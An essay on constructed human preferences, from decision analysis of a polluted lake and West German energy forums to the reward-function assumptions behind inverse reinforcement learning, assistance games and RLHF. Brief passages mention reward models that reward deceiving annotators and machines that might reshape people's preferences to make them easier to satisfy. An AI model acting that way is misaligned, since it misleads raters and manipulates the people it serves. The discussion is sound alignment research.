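Gregory and colleagues denied that people have a dollar value for the lake in their heads, but their procedure produces a utility function for it. These are consistent because the function summarizes preferences formed during the procedure. The theorem applies if a person's choices satisfy the axioms. An experimenter testing whether people have such preferences collects answers and checks them against the axioms. The analyst in the example also checks the answers, but asks the resident to revise any that don't fit. Her final answers satisfy the axioms because the procedure doesn't stop until they do. In Buchak's terms, the result is utility as the formalists understand it, a summary of preferences.

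The last stage of the method makes sense only if the groups are still forming their values. The analyst recalculates the total with different scores and weights to see which of them affect it most. If the groups still disagree about the total, the analyst may ask each one whether it could accept small changes that would bring its figure closer to the others'. This would be tampering with the evidence if the groups' values were already fixed, but it is closer to negotiation while they are forming them. Gregory and colleagues cite some encouraging evidence from 1975 that the method reduces disagreement between polarised groups.

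Decision analysts had a practical reason to want a single figure, since a polluter has to pay a definite amount. Consistency is also useful more generally. People with consistent values give compatible answers to equivalent questions, so the result depends less on which question the analyst asks last. Following the decision analyst Philippe Delquié, Slovic wrote that truth in these cases "resides in the process, rather than in the outcome".

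Others wanted to abandon the utility function as well. Slovic quotes David Krantz, who suspected that there may be nothing to maximise, because people have many goals that can't be measured on a common scale. He thought people "do and should act as problem solvers, not maximizers". Unlike Gregory and colleagues, he also rejected utility as an ideal. An analyst who agreed with him would not fault a resident for refusing to say how many dead fish are as bad as a lost species.

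Fischhoff's warning about unwarranted coherence also applies here. If people have to correct every inconsistent answer, their values will end up coherent whether or not they had any basis for them. Gregory and colleagues admitted that their method would affect people's values in ways they couldn't predict, and that as far as they knew nobody had yet used it for contingent valuation. They argued in its defence that every method affects the values it elicits, and that theirs would at least leave a record. Anyone who doubted the $6.9 million could look up which attributes the residents had considered and how they had weighted them, which isn't possible with an ordinary survey answer such as "$50".

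### A building code for preferences

If analysts build preferences, they can also build them badly. Payne, Bettman and Schkade (1999), in *Measuring Constructed Preferences*, called for a "building code" that would identify faults in the process of construction and give guidelines for reducing them. Gregory and colleagues had already matched faults with remedies for the case of environmental damage:

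| Fault | Remedy |
|---|---|
| People overlook things that matter to them | Work out a list of attributes with the people affected before asking for any values |
| People refuse to answer, or offer nothing although they care | Ask how valuable the thing is, and leave it to voters or courts to decide who pays |
| Irrelevant considerations affect the figure | Exclude them from the model, or include them separately and calculate their effect |
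| People don't understand the science | Have experts supply the facts and ask the public only about values |

Refusals are common. In one study of air quality, 35% of respondents declined to name a sum or offered nothing, though they strongly supported cleaner air on other scales. Gregory and colleagues thought that many such people were objecting to the question. If a factory has polluted a public lake, for example, residents might see no reason to pay to get back what was already theirs. Their answers would also depend on what they can afford, although the factory will be paying. Asking how much compensation they would accept doesn't solve the problem. In a real sale, a seller who demands too much keeps the goods and gets no money. Here the damage is done whatever residents answer, so nothing discourages them from naming an enormous sum.

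Payne and colleagues add that the code must depend on whether the measurement is for *design* or *prediction*. Suppose that a town will vote on a tax to clean up its lake. A researcher who wants to predict the result should not correct for people's shortcuts and prejudices, because these will also affect how they vote. If anger at the chemical company will influence votes, the survey should mention the company. A researcher who wants to help design the policy, or to set the damages, has reason to correct for the same influences. Under the American law that Gregory and colleagues discuss, the value of the damage does not depend on who caused it.

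So one person could have two sets of measured preferences, both accurate for their purpose. An estate agent who wants to know whether Nora will move soon should ask her to choose quickly between the jobs, as she might in real life. A friend helping her decide should get her to think about what she'd do with the time the shorter commute would save. Someone who believed in a hidden true ranking would say that only the friend is trying to measure it, while the last umpire would say that the friend is helping to make it.

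The journal that published the building code also printed comments on it by Gregory (1999) and by the psychologist Norbert Schwarz, whose comment was titled *Defensible Preferences and the Public* (1999). A defensible preference, as Gregory and colleagues used the phrase, comes from a procedure that its designers can explain and justify, which is a weaker requirement than accuracy. Building codes rule out houses that will fall down, but many different houses comply with them. Similarly, the same careful procedure could have produced any of the three valuations of the lake, which differ by up to $1.7 million.

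Slovic describes an argument by the philosopher Douglas MacLean about who constructs a patient's preferences when doctors seek informed consent. Many doctors had moved from deciding on a patient's behalf to explaining the options and letting the patient choose. The usual justification is that the doctor provides expertise and the patient provides preferences. MacLean objected that if patients form their preferences while the doctor is explaining, the doctor is helping to shape what they want. He thought the doctor should do this consciously but without dominating the patient. He offered no simple rules for doing so, but said the conversation would have to be longer and more interactive than usual.

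### Do careful procedures agree?

If different careful procedures led people to the same values, it would matter less that the values were constructed. West German researchers collected some of the best evidence on this in the 1980s, when the country was bitterly divided over nuclear power.

Renn (1986), in *Decision Analytic Tools for Resolving Uncertainty in the Energy Debate*, describes a study that the federal research ministry requested in 1982. Renn and his colleagues interviewed nine organisations, including the Catholic Church, the labour unions and a manufacturer of power plants, and drew up a tree of values for each. The industrialists' tree had branches for costs and competitiveness, while the Church's included modesty and fortitude. A federation of environmental groups declined to take part. The researchers then merged the nine trees into one. They persuaded the organisations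 to approve it mainly by pointing out that anyone could give any item a weight of zero, so the organisations only had to agree on which values might matter, not on how much each one did.

The researchers next organised 24 "planning cells", groups of about 25 randomly chosen citizens who received paid leave from work. Over four days, the citizens learned about four possible energy policies, two with a large role for nuclear power and two without it. They rated each policy on the main criteria, weighted the criteria and recommended a policy.

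In *An empirical investigation of citizens' preferences among four energy scenarios*, most citizens favoured one of the two moderate policies, dividing almost equally between the nuclear and the non-nuclear one. But in a simplified multiattribute model of each citizen's preferences, the most strongly antinuclear policy scored highest for more than 40% of them. The researchers found this surprising and attributed it partly to cognitive factors and the influence of groups.

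These were the same people, with the same information and far more time to think than any survey allows. If Gregory and colleagues are right to trust people's judgments about the parts of a policy over their judgments about the whole, many of the citizens recommended a policy that served their own values less well than another policy would have. But some citizens might have wanted a compromise for its own sake, because they were tired of the conflict, and a model that scores each policy separately on its consequences could easily leave that out.

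In *public value forums*, participants see where their intuitive judgements conflict with multiattribute models of their values, and work on the conflict. *Eliciting Public Values for Complex Policy Decisions* (Keeney, von Winterfeldt and Eppel, 1990) reports two such forums, also on long-term energy policy, with selected members of the West German public. Participants' judgements again conflicted substantially with the models. They were eager to resolve the inconsistencies, did so during the forum, and tended to move towards more moderate policies.

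This is evidence that people can reach a view they are content with, but weaker evidence that they already held it. People would move towards the middle if their intuitions and the model were both partly wrong, but also if they were only compromising to end an awkward disagreement with themselves. Kahneman's comparison of the two orders in his theatre-ticket problem suggests a better test. Researchers could have some participants start with their intuitions and others with the model, and see whether both groups reach the same view. The forums were also expensive and slow, and Keeney and colleagues thought them best suited to small numbers of opinion leaders and representatives of interest groups.

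Other researchers doubted that a procedure based on numbers could be fair to every kind of value. *In Search of Value Literacy* (Satterfield, 2001) argues that direct, emotionally neutral questions poorly match how people think and talk about ethical concerns for the environment, and proposes indirect methods that include narrative. Gregory and colleagues conceded that some people find it repugnant to put numbers on such things. A resident who tells a story about the lake and one who weights its attributes may both be thinking carefully, but they could easily emphasise different things. The analyst's choice of method therefore partly determines which values will count.

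Renn would not use a formula to decide the German question, because he saw no legitimate way to combine different people's weights into one set for society and considered the final weighing-up a political process. His group gave the citizens' ratings and weights to the politicians as information and left the decision to them.

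## What AI proposals assume about human reward

When a client gives conflicting answers, a decision analyst can point out the conflict and ask which answer the client wants to change. Several AI proposals leave this work to a machine that infers a reward function from what a person says or does. Researchers who build such machines have to write down their assumptions about the person, so those assumptions are fairly easy to check.

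Four assumptions matter here:

- *Existence*: a single reward function describes what the person wants.
- *Stability*: this function stays the same while the machine learns it and acts on it.
- *Knowledge*: the person knows the function, or at least acts as if they did.
- *Uniform response*: one rule links the function to the person's answers, errors included, and the rule doesn't depend on the way of asking.

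These four assumptions can fail separately. If Nora has a ranking of jobs but hasn't discovered it yet, only knowledge fails. If she knows what she wants now but will want something else in ten years, only stability fails. If she has a settled ranking but misreports it when asked to name a price, only uniform response fails. But if she forms one ranking when she chooses a job and another when she names a salary, existence fails, and the other three assumptions don't apply because she has no underlying ranking.

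### Inverse reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a designer supplies a reward function and the machine searches for behaviour that earns as much reward as possible. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, addressed the reverse problem of extracting a reward function from "observed, optimal behavior". A machine that watches Nora drive to work, for example, would look for a function under which no other route would have earned her more reward.

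Many functions pass this test. Nora's route may be the fastest, or the only one that goes past a bakery. A function that gives every outcome zero reward also passes, whatever she does, because no alternative scores higher. Ng and Russell suggested choosing a function that separates the observed behaviour from the alternatives as widely as possible. Preference reversals cause the opposite problem, because no reward function that values money makes both the choice and the price optimal.

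AIhub's *understanding the impact of misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning* (2023) explains that researchers usually assume a person follows a *stationary* policy, a rule for choosing actions that doesn't change over time, and that this policy comes from the person's reward function. They therefore assume that the reward function exists and is stable. They assume Nora knows hers only in the weaker sense, since she doesn't have to be able to say why she takes her route. AIhub compares the method to revealed preference in economics, except that it uses long sequences of actions instead of single choices.

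### The assistance game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, saw two flaws in using inverse reinforcement learning to make machines helpful. First, a robot that adopts a person's reward function as its own would try to drink coffee instead of bringing the person some, though this is easy to fix. Second, the method assumes people act as efficiently as they can, as if nobody were learning from them. Someone teaching a robot to make coffee would stop to show it where the spare supplies are, even though this takes longer.

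They proposed a game for two players, a human and a robot, which researchers now usually call an *assistance game*. It consists of a set of world states, a set of actions for each player, probabilities for how the world changes, a starting distribution, a discount factor and a reward function

R(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ)

Here s is the state of the world, aᴴ and aᴿ are what the human and the robot do, and θ (theta) stands for what the human wants. At the start, θ is drawn at random from a distribution that both players know, but only the human sees its value. Both players receive the same reward, which gives the human a reason to teach the robot about θ and the robot a reason to learn.

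Hadfield-Menell and colleagues formally define the possible values of θ as "static reward parameters, only observed by" the human. This implies that θ exists, is stable and is known to the human. It does not imply that the human responds the same way however a question is worded, because the definition allows the human's actions to depend on everything that has happened so far, which could include the wording. That assumption enters when they work out how the human and robot should behave. A human who knows θ and maximises the reward will rank the same options the same way however the robot asks, except where a different answer would teach the robot more.

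In an assistance game, the human resembles Tversky and Thaler's umpire who calls pitches as they are, because she knows θ directly. Some versions of inverse reinforcement learning assume that people usually, but not always, take the more rewarding action. The human in these versions is closer to the umpire who calls pitches as he sees them.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also compare the robot with an employee. An employer has to worry that employees have desires of their own, but with a robot "misalignment arises entirely from the information asymmetry", because designers could program in the correct reward function if they could identify it. If preferences are constructed, though, some of the missing information may not exist yet, even for the human.

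### Paperclips and staples

Their worked example is small enough to solve by hand. A person wants office supplies. Each paperclip is worth θ to her and each staple 1 − θ, where θ is between 0 and 1. She first makes two items while the robot watches. The robot then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each, which are worth:

- 90 paperclips: 90θ
- 50 of each: 50θ + 50(1 − θ) = 50
- 90 staples: 90(1 − θ)

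The robot doesn't know θ, but it assigns a probability to each possible value. Since each payoff is linear in θ, the robot can replace θ with its average, m. It should make only paperclips if 90m > 50, or m > 5/9 (about 0.56). It should make only staples if 90(1 − m) > 50, or m < 4/9 (about 0.44). In between, it should make 50 of each.

What the robot learns depends on how it expects the person to behave. Suppose it starts by treating all values of θ as equally likely, and expects her to make two staples if θ is below 1/3, two paperclips if θ is above 2/3, and otherwise one of each. If she makes two staples, the robot concludes that θ lies between 0 and 1/3. The average value in that range is 1/6, so it makes 90 staples.

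A person who ignored the robot would make two of whichever item she preferred, and one of each only if θ were exactly 0.5. But if θ is 0.49, she does better by making one of each. Two staples are worth 1.02 to her, and the 90 staples the robot then makes are worth 45.90, for a total of 46.92. One of each is worth only 1, but it leads the robot to make 50 of each, for a total of 51. In general, making two staples gives a total of 92(1 − θ), which is more than 51 only if θ is below 41/92. By the same reasoning, she should make two paperclips only if θ is above 51/92. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use this result to prove that doing what an expert would do alone is not always the best way to teach.

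The model assumes that people know their own θ precisely. The lower threshold is 41/92, or about 0.446, so someone whose θ is 0.44 should make two staples, while someone whose θ is 0.45 should make one of each.

### The same person, asked in two ways

Now suppose that the robot asks questions instead of watching. (This variation and its figures are invented for illustration.) From a series of choices, the robot finds that two paperclips are as good to her as three staples. That implies θ = 0.6, because 2 × 0.6 = 3 × 0.4. But when it asks for prices, she offers 2 cents for a paperclip and 3 cents for a staple, which implies θ = 0.4. The robot's three options are worth:

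| The robot makes | If θ = 0.6 | If θ = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 90 paperclips | 54 | 36 |
| 50 of each | 50 | 50 |
| 90 staples | 36 | 54 |

A robot that only offers choices will make 90 paperclips, and one that only asks for prices will make 90 staples. More questions of the same kind would make either robot more certain of its answer.

A robot could also ask both kinds of question and treat every answer as an equally noisy report of one θ. If a fraction w of the answers come from choices, its estimate is

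0.6w + 0.4(1 − w) = 0.4 + 0.2w

This is above 5/9 when w is above 7/9, and below 4/9 when w is below 2/9. The robot therefore makes only paperclips if more than 7/9 of the answers are choices, only staples if fewer than 2/9 are, and otherwise 50 of each. A programmer might have chosen the mix of questions for convenience, without intending it to affect what the robot makes.

The example supports assistance games in one respect. Making 50 of each is worth 50 whichever answer is right, so a robot that stays unsure and makes 50 of each loses at most 4. But the robot stays unsure only if its designers allow that one kind of question may mislead it.

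Many of Irwin and colleagues' participants contradicted themselves about cleaner air and computers, though few people would do so as much about paperclips. A machine advising a town on how to spend its money could encounter the same conflict in people's preferences.

### Reward models for chatbots

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare a language model's outputs. Engineers fit a reward model to these comparisons, then train the language model to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. The usual reward model gives each output a numerical score and predicts the probability that a person will prefer one output to another by applying the logistic function to the difference between their scores.

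| Proposal | Existence | Stability | Knowledge | Uniform response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inverse reinforcement learning | Yes | Yes | People act as if they knew | Yes: the best action, perhaps with noise |
| Assistance game (2016) | Yes | Yes, within one game | Yes | Follows from the human's rationality |
| RLHF | Yes, usually one function for all raters | Yes, across the judgements | Raters act roughly as if they knew | Yes: the logistic rule |

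RLHF commits engineers to less than the table suggests, because they can treat the scores as a summary of raters' judgements without claiming anything about what is in the raters' heads. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) points out that annotators can be fooled into approving unhelpful outputs, which rewards deception. It favours assistance games because the assistant's success then depends on the "true latent reward function" rather than on the feedback. This helps only if there is a reward function behind the feedback that the feedback can misrepresent, so an engineer who moves from RLHF to assistance games for this reason relies more heavily on the assumption that such a function exists.

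### People who are unsure or who change

The computer scientist Stuart Russell, a co-author of both the 2000 and the 2016 papers, is the best-known advocate of assistance games. In his 2019 book *Human Compatible*, he proposes three principles for designing AI. A machine's only objective should be to satisfy human preferences as fully as possible. It should start out uncertain what those preferences are, and its ultimate source of information about them should be human behaviour.

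Russell mainly criticizes the older practice of giving machines a fixed objective. People are bad at writing objectives down, and a capable machine will pursue what they wrote even when it differs from what they meant. A machine that is uncertain about the objective has a reason to ask first and to let people switch it off. Even someone who doubts that people have complete preferences can accept this criticism of fixed objectives.

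But Russell assumes a lot about the preferences the machine should be uncertain about. In *If We Succeed*, Russell (2022) defines our objectives as "our preferences among lotteries over complete futures" and says they are in us, not in the machines. Nora has trouble ranking two jobs, and a complete future would include her career and everything else that ever happens. Fischhoff and colleagues denied that people can know what they want in every possible situation.

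Russell discusses several ways in which people fall short of the simple model, including making mistakes. Someone who loses at chess has made a bad move, but a machine that assumed perfect rationality might conclude that they wanted to lose, so he infers that machines must take account of how people actually think. This example is like the two electricity tariffs in the argument over preference purification, because everyone knows that chess players generally want to win. Nobody has a similar fact to check against when Nora's choice and her matching answer conflict.

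Russell also considers the *plasticity* of preferences, their tendency to change with experience. Infants don't have the preferences of adults, so people must acquire them, perhaps partly by adopting preferences that would explain the behaviour of those around them. Plasticity raises the question of whether a machine should serve a person's preferences in 2022, their preferences in 2035 or some average of the two. It also creates the danger that a machine will gradually change people's preferences to make them easier to satisfy. Russell calls plasticity important and lists it among the open research problems.

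Russell acknowledges that preferences are malleable, but he describes the change as taking years. On that timescale, a machine can at least try to learn what a person wants in 2022. In the preference reversal experiments, the conflicting choices and prices often came from the same student within an hour or so. Averaging over time doesn't determine how much weight to give the choices and how much to give the prices.

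Dylan Hadfield-Menell, the first author of the 2016 paper, discussed its assumptions on AXRP, a podcast about research on AI risk. He called the assumption that the human observes θ at the start "wrong but perhaps useful", like all models, and said its plausibility depends on what θ represents. If θ represents a person's welfare in the sense that moral philosophers use, it could reasonably stay fixed, but people may not know it, and its connection to their behaviour could be very complicated. If it represents how someone feels from day to day, people are more likely to know it and act on it, but it doesn't stay fixed.

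Hadfield-Menell and others have developed a model, the *assistive multi-armed bandit*, that doesn't assume the person knows θ from the start. Hadfield-Menell explained on the AXRP podcast that a robot in an ordinary assistance game could watch someone pick tea or coffee and then make that drink in future, but that this would be a bad way to treat an alien who had never tried either. In the newer model, the person learns θ by trying things and receiving rewards, and the robot can help with this learning before it has learned θ itself.

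This is close to Plott's discovered preference hypothesis in mathematical form. There is still a true θ, and experience reveals it. The model suits drinks, because the alien learns something from each cup about how much it likes that drink. It suits the polluted lake less well, because a resident cannot learn from experience how many dead fish on a beach are as bad as a lost species.

Later in the interview, Hadfield-Menell comes closer to the constructive view. He suggests that learning what people value takes unavoidable effort if they generate that information by thinking hard about what they want and "what type of person they want to be". An ideal assistant would then stop short of identifying someone's whole utility function, even if it could. This argument applies equally whether people are remembering their values or forming them.

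### Ambitious value learning

In *What is ambitious value learning?*, the AI researcher Rohin Shah examines the boldest version of the idea, in which a machine would infer from human behaviour a utility function that captures what people care about, then maximise it more capably than they could. This goes further than imitation, which at best matches human performance.

Shah treats the idea as a possible answer to what he calls the *specification problem*, defining the behaviour we want from an AI system. He sets practical obstacles aside by assuming unlimited computing power and data. In this scenario, researchers could even place a person in any simulated environment, with false memories of their life so far, and see what they do. Shah assumes "by fiat" that the AI system will maximise an explicit utility function, and notes that people often justify this model with von Neumann and Morgenstern's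 theorem. But the theorem assumes consistent preferences, so it can't show that humans have a utility function for an AI system to learn.

In the discussion below the post, one participant objected to the false memories, arguing that someone with different life experiences would be a different person with different values, so watching people in many simulated lives can't reveal one consistent utility function. Someone conceded in reply that anyone who believes this has good reason to think that "the whole framework of getting the true human utility function is doomed", and suggested starting from the person as they are now, with their real memories.

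Starting from the present may not be enough. Participants also considered whether someone who hears one convincing moral argument but not another would end up with different goals in life. One thought he would have different values if he had read two particular writers in the opposite order, but he hoped that from now on the order of new arguments would rarely matter so much for what he considers very important. This is the order effect that query theory describes, but over a lifetime. His hope could in principle be tested in the same way, by giving similar people the same arguments in different orders.

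One participant offered a way to avoid the words "true utility function". In theory, one could rank all possible sequences of actions, take the best, and find a utility function for which that sequence is optimal. Such a function exists if the ranking does. The participant thought it very reasonable to accept that people have such a ranking, but that is the point in dispute. Another participant replied that producing the ranking would involve many difficult judgement calls, and that we would always worry about making mistakes by a standard we can't properly describe. The better defence was that a machine that misses the target slightly might still do very well. This defence requires only that any reasonable way of asking people would identify the same broad region of good outcomes.

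### Does the function have to be real?

An engineer can reply that a reward function is only a modelling device, like a planner's model of commuters who minimise travel time. But many reinforcement learning researchers accept the *reward hypothesis*, that all goals and purposes can be thought of as maximising a reward signal. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) lists this hypothesis among the field's dogmas and asks whether it should be part of the field's foundations.

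The reply is convincing for narrow tasks. Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe a kitchen in which a person wants either a sandwich or tomato soup, and a robot must infer which from the ingredients she prepares. Here θ only identifies the recipe she wants. If she has decided on soup, she knows that she wants it and will probably still want it in 20 minutes.

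But a modelling device doesn't support every claim researchers have made for assistance games. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues end their paper by proposing machines that "provably converge to the right purpose as they go along". If θ only summarises a person's answers, the machine converges on whatever its questions produce, just as the robot that asked for prices became increasingly sure of 0.4. A proof that the machine maximises R would still be correct, but it would no longer show that the machine does what the person wants.

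### What recent models keep and relax

Researchers have relaxed some of the assumptions, usually one at a time. In 2018, Malik and colleagues dropped perfect rationality, citing Tversky and Kahneman for the fact that people often decide badly. The human in their model still knows a fixed θ. She chooses among actions according to their *Q-values*, the total reward each can be expected to lead to. The usual rule makes an action's probability proportional to

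exp(β × Q-value)

where a higher β means a more rational person.

This model allows for error but not for framing. Describing the same medical treatments in two ways doesn't change their outcomes or their Q-values, so any rule that depends only on Q-values must predict the same choices under both descriptions. Therefore, no value of β can reproduce the framing effect in the lung cancer study.

Laidlaw and colleagues made the response model more realistic by fitting it to data. In their 2025 experiments, an assistant helps people build houses in a version of Minecraft, with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. They compared several models of the human builder. Models based on near-optimal behavior predicted five real players' actions poorly and built much faster than the players did. Models trained to imitate the players' recorded actions predicted them far better. The researchers chose a model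 that combined imitation with planning, and trained the assistant to help this simulated builder. Real participants then rated the assistant 3.1 out of 5 for helpfulness, compared with 1.7 for one trained by imitating an expert helper and 4.0 for the human expert.

This shows that assistance games can work on a much larger scale than earlier studies had tried. But the researchers supplied θ, so the result is not evidence that people have one. Players saw the finished house as a transparent blueprint on their screens, and the assistant had to guess it. People who design their own house often change their minds when they see the walls go up, which the experiment did not allow for. For future language models, Laidlaw and colleagues suggest using written task descriptions, or sets of tests a program must pass, as θ. These would also exist before the conversation starts.

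*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, including Russell, 2026) lets the human's preference change in every round, but assumes that the human always knows the current one. With enough rounds, its efficient algorithms earn on average at least about 63% of what the best fixed pair of strategies would have earned. The paper proves that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a higher share unless a widely held conjecture in computer science is false. However, the whole sequence of preferences must be fixed before play begins. If preferences can respond to earlier rounds, the paper proves that there are fundamental limits on learning to assist. Ariely and colleagues found such a response in people, whose first answer about an unpleasant sound influenced their later ones.

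*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) keeps the original arrangement, in which the human knows the objective and the robot does not. It also explains how much the robot relies on its response model. What the robot learns from an action depends on the human's entire policy, including what she would have done if she had wanted something else.

*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) comes closest to questioning whether a true utility function exists. It recasts the assistance game as a signalling game, in which the human sends the robot a set of preferences and the robot infers her tastes and how rational she is. The first version assumes a single utility scale and so a complete ranking, but the title lists incomplete preferences as a requirement for safety. A robot that allowed for these could recognise that Nora has no view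 on how $8,000 compares with 80 minutes a day. Incompleteness alone wouldn't accommodate preference reversals, though, because someone who reverses ranks the same pair in opposite orders rather than leaving it unranked.

### Where the assumptions came from

The claim that these proposals inherit a doubted premise could be about history or about logic. As history, it is only partly right. Russell's 1998 paper on inverse reinforcement learning cites economists who inferred people's objectives from their behaviour, as well as a standard textbook on multiattribute utility theory, the method that Gregory and colleagues later used to construct values for a lake. The 2016 paper's 26 references range from robotics to the economics of incentives but include nothing from the literature on constructed preferences. In *If We Succeed*, Russell traces the idea of rational action from Aristotle to von Neumann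 and Morgenstern.

AI researchers thus took their model of a person mainly from decision theory, economics and control engineering, where it was already standard. The references don't show whether they had considered and rejected the psychologists' objections or had never heard of them. Malik and colleagues cited Tversky and Kahneman as evidence that people's choices serve their wants poorly, but did not question θ itself.

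If a person has a reward function, it is fixed, she knows it, and she reports it by the same rule however she is asked, then her choices and prices should agree apart from random error. The choices and prices of Lichtenstein and Slovic's participants conflicted far too often, and too consistently in one direction, for random error to explain. At least one of the four assumptions must be false of them, but the reversals alone don't show which. Plott would drop the assumption that people know their reward function, at least for beginners, and the last umpire would drop the assumption that it exists. An engineer who wants to keep both can drop the single reporting rule instead, and try to recover the same θ using a separate rule for each way of asking.

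## Whether a better model of human error can recover the hidden reward

An engineer might assume that people's choices and the prices they state report the same hidden reward by different rules. This is an attempt at preference purification, and it models each construction effect as a bias in people's answers. To subtract the biases, the engineer has to know which answers are mistaken.

### One reversal, three explanations

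Take a person who chooses the safer bet H over the long shot L, but prices H at $3 and L at $6. At least three explanations fit her answers exactly (the true values and the sizes of the biases are invented):

| Explanation | True value of H | True value of L | How she chooses | How she prices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H is better, and pricing misleads her | $3 | $2 | Takes the option worth more | Adds $4 to a long shot because of its large prize |
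| L is better, and choosing misleads her | $3 | $6 | Adds $4 to any likely win, then takes the higher total | States the true value |
| Neither is better apart from the way of asking | None | None | Takes the likelier win | Starts from the prize and lowers it for the risk |

A machine that has to pick a bet for her should pick H if the first explanation is right and L if the second is. If the third is right, she has no preference for the machine to find until someone decides how to ask her.

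Offering her cash as well doesn't show which explanation is right. Suppose she takes $3.50 over either bet. On the first explanation, she does so because the bets are worth only $3 and $2 to her. On the second, cash is a certain win and so gets the extra $4, and its total of $7.50 beats $7 for H and $6 for L. On the third, she takes the cash because it is the most likely win. Tversky and colleagues would call this pattern overpricing of L, but as Slovic warned, using that term doesn't mean that choice reveals the true preference.

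Psychologists have evidence for both biases in the table: scale compatibility in prices and prominence in choices. But knowing that people take shortcuts in both tasks doesn't show which task brings them closer to what they want.

### Any reward fits some planner

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that the problem is general. They describe a person by a reward function R and a *planner* p, which is a rule that turns any reward function into behaviour. The planner contains all of the person's rationality and all of their biases. The behaviour is a *policy*, π, which specifies what the person would do in every situation. A planner and a reward function fit the person if

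p(R) = π

Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the machine already knows the whole policy, π, so it has nothing more to learn by watching. Even so, every reward function fits π, given a suitable planner. The one-line proof is to choose the planner that produces π whatever reward function it receives.

Some of the pairs that fit are absurd. Let 0 be the reward function that gives everything zero. Let R_π be the one that gives 1 to whatever the person actually does in each situation and 0 to anything else. The *indifferent* planner p_π always produces π, and the *greedy* planner p_g takes the action with the highest immediate reward. A minus sign in front of a planner means that it reverses the sign of the reward function before using it, so −p(R) = p(−R). Armstrong and Mindermann call these three pairs degenerate:

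| Pair | What it implies about the person |
|---|---|
| (p_π, 0) | She wants nothing and would act the same way whatever she wanted |
| (p_g, R_π) | She wants to do exactly what she does, so she never makes a mistake |
| (−p_g, −R_π) | She wants to avoid everything she does, and always does the worst thing |

The same reversal of signs works on any pair that fits:

(−p)(−R) = p(−(−R)) = p(R) = π

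Suppose we want the machine to find the pair (p, R), where p accurately describes a person's biases and R is the right reward function. The pair (−p, −R) predicts the same behaviour in every situation. A machine that settled on −R would try to bring about whatever she wants least. Her protests wouldn't correct it, because the reversed pair predicts them too.

Nora's route past the bakery showed a milder form of this problem that arises even when people are perfectly rational. Researchers can resolve much of it by observing the person in more environments, such as a town where the bakery is elsewhere. More environments don't help when the planner is unknown, because the reversed pair fits the person's behavior in all of them. Armstrong and Mindermann add that whatever the machine does, it can't rule out a loss at least half as large as the worst one possible.

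### Why simplicity doesn't help

When several theories fit the same data, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of a pair by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it, and argue as follows:

1. Running the planner on the reward function gives the policy. A program for any pair that fits therefore becomes a program for the policy with a short addition, so the pair can't be much simpler than the policy.
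2. Given the policy, a few more instructions are enough to produce any of the three degenerate pairs. They are therefore about as simple as a pair that fits can be.
3. Reversing the signs in a pair also takes only a few instructions, so (−p, −R) is about as simple as (p, R).

For example, if the policy takes a million bits and each conversion takes 100, every pair that fits takes at least 999,900 bits, and a degenerate pair takes at most 1,000,100. Selecting for simple explanations therefore gives almost no basis for rejecting the degenerate pairs, and no useful way to tell R from −R.

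A preference for shorter descriptions would favour the degenerate pairs if the intended pair of planner and reward were much longer. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that it is, because it has to include the exact size of every bias. In one of their examples, Ariely and colleagues' experiment with social security numbers, the planner would have to specify why an arbitrary number seemed to affect people's offers for chocolate more than their offers for wine.

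The argument has a gap, because a program's length depends on the language it is written in. Someone could design a language in which a single character stands for the intended pair. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore assume a language in which basic operations, such as reversing a sign, take little code. This seems reasonable, since a language designed around the intended pair would already contain the answer. They also consider requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex. This requirement excludes the three degenerate pairs in the table, but not others that combine them, and the reversed pair meets it whenever the intended pair does.

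Scientists can usually ignore ambiguity of this kind. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a forum post about the theorem, compares the ambiguity to that between two physical theories that make identical predictions. The post notes that no data can distinguish such theories, but that this makes no practical difference because either can be used for prediction. But a machine that acts on a person's behalf also needs to know what to aim for, and R and −R give it opposite aims.

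People nevertheless judge what others want all the time, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share *normative assumptions* about which wants are likely and what counts as roughly rational, and that they can't have learned these from observation alone. A machine would need some of these assumptions too.

Evidence about how someone reached a decision might reduce the number of assumptions needed. In another of Armstrong and Mindermann's examples, Alice has a very strong poker hand and decides to match Bob's bet. She may want his money and expect her cards to win. Or she may hope to seduce him by letting him win, and take his confidence as a sign that he has the one hand that beats hers. These aims are exact opposites, but either would explain her decision. If we could read the program in her head and saw that it estimated her chances from the cards, we would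 conclude that she wanted the money. But we would first have to know which parts of the program represented the cards, and finding those parts in a human brain is a hard problem in itself.

Schkade and Johnson's measurements of how long people looked at each part of a bet are a modest step in this direction. They help explain how someone arrives at a price of $6 for the long shot, but they don't show whether giving the prize so much weight is a mistake.

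### Specifying the bias in advance

The most direct reply to the theorem is to supply the missing assumptions. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) describes a program that infers what someone wants while allowing for false beliefs and temptation. The program models temptation with *hyperbolic discounting*, in which a reward d steps away counts for 1/(1 + kd) of its full value, where k measures impatience.

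In their main example, a person walks through a small grid of streets to get lunch. Suppose a vegetarian cafe is worth 10 to her, a donut shop is worth 6, and k is 1 (all invented values). At the start, the shop is three steps away and the cafe is five, so the shop counts for 6/4 = 1.5 and the cafe for 10/6 = 1.67, and she sets off for the cafe. When she reaches the shop's door, the cafe is still two steps away and counts for 10/3 = 3.33, while the shop counts for the full 6, so she goes in. If she had foreseen this, she might have taken a longer route that avoided the shop.

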